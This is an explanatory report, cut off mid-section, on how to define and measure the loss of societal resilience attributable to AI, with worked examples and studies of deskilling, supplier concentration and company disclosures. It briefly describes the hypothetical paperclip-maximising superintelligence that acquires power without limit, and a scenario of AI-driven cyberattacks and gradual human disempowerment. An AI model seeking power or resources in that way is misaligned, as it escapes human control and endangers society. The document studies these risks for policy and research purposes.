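# Measuring loss of societal resilience attributable to AI

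## What it means for AI to weaken a society's resilience

Societal resilience is a society's capacity to keep essential functions going through a shock and to restore them afterwards. These functions include electricity, payments, hospital care, courts, elections and news that people can check. A shock is a sudden event that strains them, such as a flood, a bank run, a cyberattack or an epidemic. Two countries can experience similar shocks and fare very differently, often because of things nobody paid attention to beforehand, such as household savings or a paper procedure that still worked when the computers failed.

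Some researchers think that AI could weaken a society's resilience. They mostly worry about the combined effect of many systems that each do limited damage. For example, one system might displace workers, another might fill the news with fabrications, and a third might give criminals a new way into a power grid. A society that has lost resilience in this way can look healthy until a shock hits it, so the claim is hard to test in the years when a warning would be useful.

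### The accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, named the claim and stated it most explicitly. The paper is about existential risk, the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, and it distinguishes two ways AI might cause either.

According to the decisive hypothesis, catastrophe comes abruptly from a single superintelligent system (one more capable than humans) whose goals do not match ours. The standard example is a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computing power, which makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing in the process limits it. According to the accumulative hypothesis, many AI systems, none of them necessarily superintelligent, cause minor disruptions that build up, interact and weaken resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable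 collapse". Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which are individually trivial but significant in total.

She borrows the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts, say, with an error in one automated system. It spreads through the connections between systems, as a trading error can set off a chain of automated trades. It may grow as it spreads, because other systems build on the faulty output or because the effect loops back to where it began. In the accumulative case, each kind of AI disturbs only a cluster of institutions, but the clusters overlap, and disturbances from different clusters reinforce one another. Her claim about resilience itself is that the society meanwhile gets worse at correcting itself, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to die away.

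Kasirzadeh draws the path to collapse as a zigzag, with partial recoveries along a worsening trend, so a single year, good or bad, can neither refute nor confirm the idea. She also puts no units on the time axis and gives no date by which the trend should be visible.

Her example is a thought experiment set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, fabricated media have made public argument nearly impossible, attackers use household devices to attack infrastructure, and automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down financial markets, riots follow, people who no longer believe official sources do not cooperate with the response,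 and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario is a poor guide to measurement in one respect. Kasirzadeh's general argument is that a sufficiently fragile society could fall to a modest disturbance, but simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would do terrible damage even to a society in excellent condition. A clearer case for the hypothesis would be a society that suffered lasting harm from an ordinary shock of a size it had absorbed twenty years earlier.

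Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence about how fast trouble spreads, but weaker evidence about irreversibility, since states, markets and power grids came through it. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small effects over so long a time. She replies that this complexity is a reason to build mechanisms that monitor critical thresholds, measure how effects compound and detect early signals of instability. She concedes that such mechanisms "require significant development" and that finding early warning signals remains an open question, so she describes the kind of instrument the hypothesis needs without showing that anyone can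 build one.

Measuring resilience is still largely worthwhile if unrecoverable collapse seems far-fetched. Kasirzadeh allows a weaker reading in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential, and a country that needs three years to recover from a shock that once took it six months has a serious problem in any case.

### What one would have to observe

If AI is weakening a society's resilience, shocks of a given size should do more damage than they used to, or take longer to repair. A count of AI-related harms does not establish this, because harms can increase without the society becoming more fragile. For example, fraud can double while banks and victims recover from each case as well as before.

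AI must also be part of the cause. Trust in government, household savings and hospital staffing all change for reasons unrelated to AI, and several were changing before chatbots existed. The hypothesis is wrong if resilience would have fallen just as far without AI.

Finally, the hypothesis requires a threshold, a level of weakness beyond which an ordinary shock does lasting damage. Without one, a decline in resilience brings roughly proportional harm, which can be repaired as it occurs. This is the hardest of the commitments to check, because the most direct way to confirm a threshold is to cross it. Kasirzadeh says in a footnote that setting its value would involve risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and regular updating, but she leaves the value beyond the scope of her paper. Nobody can yet use the hypothesis to tell how close a particular country is to the threshold,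 or whether power grids and public trust have the same kind of threshold.

Evidence for one of these commitments does little to support the others. Convincing evidence that trust has fallen by some measure does not prove that AI contributed to the fall. Researchers could also show convincingly that AI affects jobs without establishing whether any threshold is near.

This argument is easy to confuse with the one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which is about human influence. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests tolerably well partly because they cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI supplies both, that need disappears. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. This process needs no triggering shock, and in the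 milder version output grows and people may even be richer. A society could therefore keep functioning through every shock, and so be resilient, while its members lost their say in how it was run. The paper calls for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment, and some of the data needed would also be used to measure resilience, above all the share of income that goes to workers, but a fall in that share would mean different things in the two arguments.

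### Resilience to AI and resilience lost because of AI

The phrase "AI resilience" is now common but has no settled meaning. More than 50 experts gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* and could not entirely agree on a definition. A backup team took it to mean restoring a system after an AI agent had corrupted it, while an infrastructure team took it to mean not depending on a single model's price or availability. Both definitions describe properties of a firm's software. For a whole society, we need to distinguish two other meanings.

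A society's resilience to AI is how well it would withstand harms that AI causes. It is more resilient if, for example, its banks can spot a cloned voice on the telephone and its health service could contain an outbreak of a pathogen designed with AI's help.

When AI weakens a society's resilience, it reduces the society's general capacity to cope with shocks, and the shock that exposes the loss may have no connection with AI. Suppose a bank closes its branches because a chatbot now deals with most customers, and then a storm knocks out the mobile network for a week. The bank's customers cannot get cash, although AI neither caused the storm nor malfunctioned during it. A society can lose this general capacity even as it gets better at handling threats from AI. The same bank may have become much better at catching cloned voices while it was closing branches.

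In the MISTER scenario, AI both weakens the society and causes the shock it faces. Researchers have to measure these two effects separately, because one can learn little from a survey of defences against AI-enabled attacks about how a country would now cope with a flood.

### Why the quantity is a net one

AI can also make a society more resilient. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, gives the example of cyberdefence, where AI can find and patch weaknesses in software and speed up the response to an attack. He adds that organisations with little money will find such defences much harder to deploy, so the gain may go mostly to those who were already safe. AI might also make cities more resilient. The Rockefeller Foundation has announced a $50 million partnership with the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a stake in the AI company OpenAI, to improve public services through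 AI. The partnership has no results yet, but better-run cities could in principle also be more resilient.

An invented example shows how gains and losses combine. A water company adopts an AI system that locates burst mains. Before, when a storm broke several pipes, engineers took 24 hours to find the breaks and 12 to repair them. The AI finds the breaks in 4 hours, but the company has meanwhile let some of its repair crew go, so repairs take 20. In some storms, the link to the AI service also fails. The engineers, now out of practice, then need 30 hours to find the breaks, and repairs still take 20.

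| Storm | Hours to restore water without AI | Hours with AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipes burst, AI link holds | 36 | 24 | 12 hours faster |
| Pipes burst, AI link fails | 36 | 50 | 14 hours slower |

If the link fails in one storm out of ten, AI saves the company an average of 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 14 = 9.4 hours per storm. The link would have to fail in about 46% of storms before the average turned negative. By this average, AI has made the company more resilient. Someone worried about accumulation would look instead at the bottom row and ask how many neighbouring companies depend on the same link. Both readings are correct, but they answer different questions, so researchers have to state in advance which one they mean to answer.

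In the example, the extra repair crew and the engineers' skill at finding leaks by hand are buffers, reserves that absorb a shock and otherwise sit idle. Because they look like waste on a dry day, a company cutting costs gives them up first. Outsiders cannot directly observe how the company would perform in a storm, so they need an indicator, an observable figure that stands in for it, such as the number of engineers who have located a break without software in the past year. An indicator can mislead, for instance if the company has engineers practise this only in good weather. The column headed "without AI" is a counterfactual, what would have happened without the cause under study. A hypothetical table can include this column, but once a real company has adopted the system, nobody can observe the same storm hitting it without the system, so researchers have to reconstruct the column from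 other companies or earlier years.

The quantity to be measured throughout is the attributable loss, roughly the difference between a society's resilience with AI as deployed and the resilience it would have had if AI had not been deployed. AI may turn out to have increased resilience instead.

### Who wants the measurement

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, according to AISI's *Our Research Agenda*. Its Societal Resilience team is responsible for monitoring how people and organisations use frontier AI and for giving the government risk assessments. The team does this because, as it writes in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted*, reliable data are lacking on how different sectors use advanced AI and to what effect. It has started with four priority areas. One is critical overreliance, where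 operators of energy grids, supply chains or telecommunications come to depend on AI for important decisions. The others are emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and crime, and instability in financial markets as AI agents make more of the trades.

Most of that list concerns resilience to AI. Fraud and manipulation by companion chatbots, for example, are AI-enabled harms. Overreliance comes closest to attributable loss, because dependence on AI can erode buffers such as the ability to run a grid by hand. The team also plans to study how individual harms could cascade into systemic crises, and to build indicators that follow these risks over time. It chooses harms that it believes it can feasibly track and mitigate. That is sensible for a small team with a limited budget, but it favours visible harms over the slow, diffuse ones that the accumulative hypothesis is mainly about.

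The other large interested party is the OpenAI Foundation. Its website describes an initial $25 billion commitment across two programmes, AI resilience and curing diseases. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) also reports that the pledge, made in October 2025, covers both, though ITPro attributes the full amount to societal resilience. A firmer figure for resilience alone comes from Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme. He wrote in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half of one per cent of the joint pledge.

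His programme starts with biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. This work is again mostly defence against harms from AI. The foundation treats work on AI's economic effects as part of the same agenda but runs it as a separate programme, to which it has given $250 million, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s quiet co-founder steps out*. That programme is the most likely to produce data on savings, wages and the other economic buffers. A funder on this scale would need an estimate of the loss attributable to AI to decide how much to spend on restoring lost buffers, as opposed to blocking new kinds of attack.

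Estimating how much AI has weakened a society's resilience requires a definition exact enough that two people could apply it and agree. The next step is to choose indicators for institutions and their dependence on AI, for information systems and for economic buffers, and to decide whether to combine them into a single index. Researchers can then look for a decline over time and try to separate AI's share of it from other causes. Generative AI has spread unevenly, which offers some natural experiments for doing this. The falling share of income paid to workers is a good test of the methods because economists have argued over its causes for years. Stress tests offer another way to study resilience, by applying a simulated shock and observing what fails. The final steps are to ask whether any of these methods could give a warning while there was still time to act, and then to judge what the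 evidence supports.

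## Defining the quantity to be measured

Two towns can run their clinics, buses and waterworks equally well for ten years without a flood and differ only in what would happen if the river flooded, and their records may not show this difference. Resilience is therefore what philosophers call a disposition, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A glass is fragile because it would break if struck, and it is just as fragile while it sits safely on a shelf. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object need never behave in any particular way to have its dispositions.

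In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to tie properties such as solubility to tests. By his rule, if someone puts a thing into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether things that have never been in water are soluble. Similarly, a ranking of countries by how they came through their last disaster would leave out the countries that have gone longest without one.

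A definition that covers them has to use the word "would". On the simplest one, the simple conditional analysis, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. A hospital is then fragile to cyberattack if and only if its care would break down during one. This is close to what most people mean. However, *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* reports that philosophers widely reject the analysis because of two kinds of counterexample, masks and finks. Close analogues of both occur in real disasters.

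### How a shock can mislead an observer

A glass wrapped in packing material would survive a blow, yet it seems as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the packing a mask. *Teleological Dispositions* (Kroll, 2017) describes a similar case, in which a poison is disposed to kill even though a person who swallows it could take the antidote in time.

A rescue can hide a society's fragility in the same way. Suppose attackers disable a hospital's AI scheduling system and the hospital cannot cope, but ambulances take its patients to a neighbouring hospital, which treats them all. The city's figures then show no harm. If the neighbour later buys the same system from the same supplier, one attack can disable both hospitals, leaving nowhere to send the patients. This masking is a particular problem for Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, because the institutions that usually rescue others may be weakening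 at the same time as the ones they rescue.

A fink changes the disposition at the moment of the test. In the standard example, a device senses when a conductor is about to touch a dead electrical wire and instantly makes the wire live, so current flows. The device can also work in reverse, cutting off a live wire when a conductor comes near. Similarly, a government with empty reserves may pass an emergency budget within days of a flood, and an observer would then credit the country with money it did not have before the flood. Conversely, a town may have many trained volunteers who all stay at home when the flood comes because their own houses are under water.

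In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis proposed a repair, which is to hold fixed the internal property that causes the response and ask what that property and the stimulus would together bring about. For a hospital, this means asking how it would get through an attack with the staff, stocks and procedures it had the day before. As Schlosser points out, the repair deals with finks but not with masks, since packing leaves the structure of the glass unchanged.

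Shocks also have slower effects on institutions. A hospital hit by a cyberattack may spend the next year practising with paper records, so its performance during the attack soon no longer reflects its resilience. Even a drill can have this effect if staff know about it in advance and rehearse.

A sturdy thing can break for a reason that has little to do with its strength. Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. A bystander who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart. A payment system could fail in much the same way if officials shut it down after a harmless intrusion. The outage would be real, but engineers would not find its cause by looking for a weakness in the payment system.

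Gebharter (2021), in *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions*, notes that no conditional account yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. Researchers can measure resilience without such an account if they specify the conditions. The packed glass would survive a blow with its packing in place and break without it, whether or not we call it fragile. Likewise, researchers can report how a hospital would perform both with its neighbour's help and alone.

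### Four choices to make first

Words such as "fragile" don't specify a stimulus or a response, so philosophers translate them into longer descriptions that do, such as "disposed to break in response to being struck". A definition of "resilient" also needs to specify both.

*Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), from the American policy research institution RAND, defines resilience as "the ability to withstand shocks, adapt, and recover". It proposes making resilience the central goal of public policy while AI spreads, replacing what it describes as a do-nothing approach to social media and a wait-and-see approach to AI. The definition is clear enough to debate as a goal, but it is not yet a measure. A country could become better at withstanding shocks and worse at recovering from them, and the definition does not settle whether that country has become more resilient overall.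 Including "adapt" also affects what is counted. An emergency budget is an adaptation, so it counts as resilience under RAND's definition, but it would not count if we followed Lewis and held the country's condition fixed at the day before the flood.

To turn such a definition into a measure, researchers have to make four choices.

**Resilience of what?** The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that resilience is not primarily an attribute of individuals and that national security institutions too often treat it as one. If a hospital keeps treating 90 patients a day through an attack because its nurses work double shifts, its output looks resilient, but the nurses cannot do the same again next month. Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the system. Some philosophers hold that a thing can become more vulnerable without any change inside it. For example, if an overseas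 AI supplier closes its backup data centre, every hospital that relies on the supplier becomes more vulnerable, though nothing in those hospitals has changed. Researchers who define the system as the hospital alone will need to record its outside dependencies separately.

A measure of resilience has to specify the shock, because a society may cope well with floods and badly with bank runs. Even "a flood" covers many cases. The philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman suggested that one object is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the cases in which someone strikes it. This allows for degrees of fragility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is very hard to say how much weight each case should get. The verdict on the water company's AI depended on a weight of this kind, the share of storms in which the link failed.

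Researchers should also define the shock by its cause, for example "a criminal group with a given budget attacks the hospital". If they define it as "the scheduling system goes down for a week", they leave out any change that AI has made to the odds of the attack succeeding.

Resilience varies between groups, so a measure of it should specify whose resilience is being measured. The total amount of care a city provides can hold steady during an attack while patients who cannot use a booking app get none. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, judges AI by the benefit left after subtracting the costs of AI incidents, and acknowledges that his scenarios leave out how benefits and costs fall on rich and poor. That simplification is reasonable in an argument about competition between nations, but it could hide most of the damage in a measure of societal resilience.

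The definition must specify the period over which loss is measured and how losses within it are combined. If one hospital loses half its capacity for a day and another loses a tenth for a month, which one lost more depends on how we add up the daily losses.

### Measuring depth and duration together

Engineers who study earthquakes have a standard way to do the adding up. Bruneau and colleagues (2003), in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*, plotted the quality of a community's infrastructure over time as a percentage, Q(t). It stands at 100 before the earthquake, falls at time t₀ and returns to 100 at time t₁. The loss of resilience is the area between full performance and actual performance:

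R = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

A larger R is worse. Suppose an attack cuts a hospital to 60% of its normal work, and it recovers in a straight line over ten days. The area is that of a triangle, ½ × 40 × 10 = 200 percentage-point days, equal to two full days of lost work. Another hospital falls only to 90% but stays there for 20 days, then recovers at once. Its area is also 200 percentage-point days (10 × 20).

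It is debatable whether the two hospitals did equally well. *Resilience as a Unifying Concept* finds two concepts of resilience in use across fields such as materials science, psychology and ecology. One is the ability to return to a reference state after a disturbance, and the other is the maintenance of some property during it. The hospital that fell to 60% did better at returning, and the one that stayed at 90% did better at maintaining care. The area puts both on one scale, but it lets a short collapse count the same as a long inconvenience. That makes the area alone a poor measure for intensive care, so researchers should also report the lowest point.

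The formula also assumes that recovery happens. If a hospital settles at 95% and stays there, the area grows by 5 points every day and reaches 1,825 in a year, far more than in either example above. The accumulative hypothesis predicts this kind of lasting damage. Its measured size depends on when researchers stop counting, so they should fix the stopping date before they see the data.

### The loss attributable to AI

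To bring AI into the definition, let Y(a,s) be the performance of an institution or a whole society. The letter a is 1 with AI as deployed and 0 without it, and s is 1 if the shock happens and 0 if it does not. That gives four values. The drop that the shock causes is

D(a) = Y(a,0) − Y(a,1)

and the attributable loss is the difference between the drop with AI and the drop without it:

Attributable loss = D(1) − D(0)

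A positive figure means AI has made the shock more damaging, and a negative one means AI has added resilience. For example, without AI, a hospital would treat 100 patients on an ordinary day and 90 a day during a cyberattack. With AI, it treats 120 on an ordinary day but only 80 a day during the attack, because its staff no longer know how to plan a ward by hand.

| | No attack | Cyberattack | Drop |
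|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| With AI | 120 | 80 | 40 |

The attributable loss is 40 − 10 = 30 patients a day. Anyone who judged the hospital only on ordinary weeks would see a 20% improvement and no sign of this loss.

Rearranging the terms shows where the 30 comes from:

D(1) − D(0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

The first bracket is the number of patients AI adds in calm times, here 20. The second is the number it adds during the attack, here −10. The attributable loss is positive whenever AI helps more in calm times than during a shock, even if it helps in both.

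These figures are daily, and accounting for how long the disruption lasts can reverse the result. Suppose the hospital recovers from the attack in two days with AI but would have taken ten without it. It then loses 40 × 2 = 80 patients in total with AI, against 10 × 10 = 100 without, so the attributable loss is −20. To include duration, researchers can define Y as the hospital's total output over the chosen period, which brings the calculation close to Bruneau's area.

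"Without AI" also needs a definition. A hospital that had never bought an AI system might have bought conventional scheduling software instead, and treated 110 patients a day normally and 80 during an attack. The drop without AI would then be 30, and AI's share of the damage would shrink from 30 patients a day to 10. The rest would come from computerisation in general. Researchers who compare a hospital today with the same hospital in 2019 will tend to attribute the damage from computerisation to AI as well.

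### Drop or level

Suppose instead that the hospital with AI treats 95 patients a day during the attack, rather than 80. The drop with AI is then 120 − 95 = 25, against 10 without it, so the attributable loss is still positive, at 15 patients a day. But on the worst day of the attack, the hospital treats more patients than the 90 it would have treated without AI. AI has therefore made the hospital less resilient if resilience is measured by the size of the drop, but more resilient if it is measured by the level of care during the attack.

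The other three values stay the same, so the verdicts depend only on how the hospital with AI performs during the attack:

| Patients a day with AI, during attack | Judged by the drop | Judged by the level |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 | AI made it worse | AI made it worse |
| Between 90 and 110 | AI made it worse | AI made it better |
| More than 110 | AI made it better | AI made it better |

Percentages do not settle the matter. At 95 patients, the drop is 21% with AI and 10% without.

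The drop and the level can each mislead if used alone. A badly run hospital that treats 70 patients in ordinary weeks and 68 during an attack has a drop of only 2, which looks excellent because the hospital treated so few patients to begin with. If only the level is used, any institution that grows large enough will look resilient, even if it loses much of its capacity as soon as it is attacked.

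The choice between the level and the drop should depend on whether people have come to rely on the extra output. If 100 patients a day still need the hospital, an attack leaves 10 of them untreated without AI and 5 with it, so the level is the right measure. But if the region has closed a clinic because the hospital can now take 120, then 120 patients arrive each day, an attack leaves 25 untreated, and the drop is the right measure. Likewise, the level suits drinking water, since people need about as much after the water company improves as they did before, and the drop suits electronic payments, since people stop carrying cash once these are reliable.

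This kind of dependence is central to the worry about accumulation, so the drop is the better default for testing that worry. The level should still be reported alongside the drop, because a government that saw only the drop might give up a system that saves lives even during an attack.

Jackson's net benefit is closer to the level, but it also counts ordinary days. Applied to the first version of the hospital, a simple form of his standard counts 20 extra patients as a gain from AI on every ordinary day and 10 fewer as a loss on every day of attack. The net benefit would be positive unless attacks took up more than 243 days of the year. This is a poor way to judge resilience, though it may be a sensible way to judge an investment in routine eye operations, because an extra eye operation in March does not help someone who has a heart attack during a cyberattack in June.

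### Which of the four values anyone can observe

On any given day, a hospital either has AI or does not, and is either under attack or not. Researchers can therefore observe only one of its four values at a time, and must estimate the other three from other days, other hospitals or simulations.

| Value | When someone can observe it directly | Where other evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Y(1,0): AI, no shock | On any ordinary day after adoption | Indicators of institutions, information systems and economic buffers, alone or in an index |
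| Y(1,1): AI, shock | Only during a real shock | Stress tests, and time series that show slower recovery from small disturbances |
| Y(0,0): no AI, no shock | Before adoption | Methods for separating AI from other causes, including natural experiments among late adopters |
| Y(0,1): no AI, shock | Only if a shock came before adoption | Similar places without AI that suffer the same shock |

Once the hospital has adopted AI, both values in the bottom half of the table are counterfactual. Records from before adoption can stand in for them, but become less reliable as staffing, budgets and patients change. The argument over the falling labour share shows that even a calm-time counterfactual can be hard to establish, even with decades of data and no shock to simulate.

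Indicators are also limited because they mostly track the causal basis of resilience, meaning the features that would help a society withstand a shock, and these can differ between societies. One country may get through a recession on household savings and another on generous unemployment benefits, so low savings are a warning sign in the first country but may mean little in the second.

Y(0,1) is the hardest to estimate. Switching the AI off during a drill can mislead, because people may now manage worse without AI than they did before they had it. The water company's engineers needed 36 hours to restore the supply before they had AI. With the system switched off today, they would need 50, the same as when the link fails in a real storm. A researcher who used the drill as the "without AI" figure would subtract 50 from 50 and conclude that AI had added no time to the recovery in such a storm,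 when it had added 14 hours.

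## Indicators of weaker institutions and dependence on AI

Most published figures on institutions measure how they perform on ordinary days. Courts report how many cases they clear, hospitals how long patients wait, and power companies how many minutes customers go without power. As in the earlier hospital example, AI can improve these figures while the institutions' reserves shrink.

Suppose four benefits offices each have 20 caseworkers who spend six hours a day deciding claims. A decision takes two hours by hand, so each office makes 60 a day and the four make 240. An AI system then drafts the decisions, and the agency closes three of the offices. The remaining 20 caseworkers issue all 240 decisions, waiting times stay the same and the wage bill falls by three quarters. But the caseworkers now have only 30 minutes for each draft. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, they can check 160 drafts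 a day, and the other 80 go out unchecked. If the system fails, they can decide at most 60 of the day's 240 claims by hand.

Waiting times don't measure what an institution could still do if its AI failed or produced bad output. Researchers also need indicators of this reserve capacity. One way to judge a proposed indicator is to ask whether it would change if the reserve capacity disappeared while the service stayed good. For example, the number of caseworkers who have decided a claim by hand in the past year would fall.

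### Staff, fallbacks, suppliers and review

Staff counts are a poor measure of how many people can do a job. RAND's *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers* (2026) describes how American states paid unemployment benefits at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Their systems depended on COBOL, an old programming language that introductory courses now rarely teach. When 24 million workers lost their jobs, states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep the systems running. AI was not involved, but the same thing could happen to any skill that employers stop hiring for. A count of current staff would not have included the retired programmers, so it would not have shown the loss when they became too old to return.

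The number of trainees can fall years before the number of qualified staff does, so it gives earlier warning of a decline. RAND argues that students will avoid long training for careers they expect AI to end. It proposes a reserve of critical workers who recertify periodically and take part in drills. If the workers recertified without AI, the reserve would also supply data that researchers now lack.

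One indicator of an institution's dependence on AI is how much of the normal workload staff completed the last time they followed the plan for working by hand, for instance in a planned switch-off, and how long ago that was. This is a better indicator than whether a written plan exists, because most large institutions have one.

Counting suppliers requires care because products with different names can depend on the same model. Economists who study market concentration use an "effective number", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. If a region's hospitals divide their scheduling equally among four products, the effective number is 4. If three of those products run on one company's model, the models' shares are 75% and 25%, and the effective number is 1/(0.75² + 0.25²) = 1.6.

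AI and the infrastructure it helps run can depend on each other. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on critical infrastructure in the United States, that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, while AI itself needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A grid operator should therefore record whether the AI it would use to restore power after a blackout would still have power itself. Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to intervene in real time or reverse course. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, exposing themselves to cyber threats they are still struggling to contain. The precedent makes the worry reasonable but doesn't show how far the process has gone. Researchers could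 measure that by asking the same operators every year which automated decisions a person can still stop, and how many minutes that person has to do so.

The ability to review AI output is harder to observe, because institutions record approvals but not how carefully staff reviewed the work. The rate at which staff overrule the AI is an unreliable indicator, because it can also fall when the AI improves. If reviewers catch half of all errors and the AI's error rate drops from 10% to 4%, they will overrule 2% of its drafts instead of 5%, although they are as careful as before. A manager can test reviewers directly by planting known errors among the drafts and counting how many they find.

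### Skill after the AI is withdrawn

The most direct indicator is how well people work without AI after a period of using it, because they would have to do so in an outage. Some of the best data come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors already track the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

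*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI was on some days and off others because of a trial under way there. The study compared examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

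This design has no control group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists trends over time, season and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations for the fall. The mix of patients is a serious concern because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. That freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with AI. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether busier doctors had hurried.

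With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% from before they had it. They may have become less attentive even with the AI's help, but a change in patients or a heavier workload could also have lowered detection rates both with and without it. Data from clinics that went through the same suspension without adopting AI would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

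A Norwegian trial with a different design found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
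|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI, but the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were gaining practice throughout the study, which could have hidden a loss. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held steady. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls that result reassuring, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors' skills can change for other reasons over three years.

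The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish study's timing is more relevant to the start of a sudden outage, when people would have been using AI the day before. The Norwegian study's timing is a better guide to how they would cope if the outage lasted for months.

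Beginners who use AI may fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned classes totalling nearly a thousand pupils to practise mathematics with a ChatGPT-style assistant, a version that gave hints instead of answers, or only their books and notes. The assistant raised practice scores by 48% over books and notes, and the hints version raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, pupils who had used the plain assistant scored 17% lower than those who had used books, while the hints group did about as well as the books group. In this trial, practice scores, which measure output, were therefore a poor indicator of how much pupils had learned.

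The tool's design evidently matters, and AI may even help some trainees. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study included only six doctors. An institution should test recent recruits separately from veterans, since a good average across all staff could hide recruits' weaker skills until the veterans retire.

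### What companies disclose

Few institutions publish tests like these, so researchers also look for signs of dependence in existing documents. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, funded by AISI's Societal Resilience team, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. On a sample of 474 passages also labelled by a person, the model found 97% of the risk passages, and 82% of its risk labels were correct.

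Most of these mentions contain little detail. Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive if it describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met that standard for AI risk. A typical report only named an area of concern, such as regulation. Many of the risks were also unrelated to resilience, because the largest category was competition and strategy. The category closest to dependence, risk from third parties and supply chains, rose from 0.3% to 12.2% of reports.

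The model flagged past harm from AI in only seven reports, and when the researchers read the passages, they found that only four of the reports described real incidents caused by AI. We can learn almost nothing from this about how often AI fails, because companies have little reason to describe failures to their shareholders. Of the 140 energy reports from 2025, 80% did not mention AI risk. That would be alarming if energy companies were using AI without discussing the risks, but they may just be using less AI than other companies.

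Annual reports can show what boards are paying attention to and which suppliers they name, and can help researchers decide which operators to ask for fallback tests. They cannot establish whether a company could run without its AI, and they do not cover courts, public hospitals or government agencies, because these are not listed companies.

### Borrowed rates of erosion

With so few direct measurements, it is tempting to take a rate of decline from another field. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, does this in a model of government after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. The model follows C, the capacity of people in an institution to contest and change the AI's recommendations:

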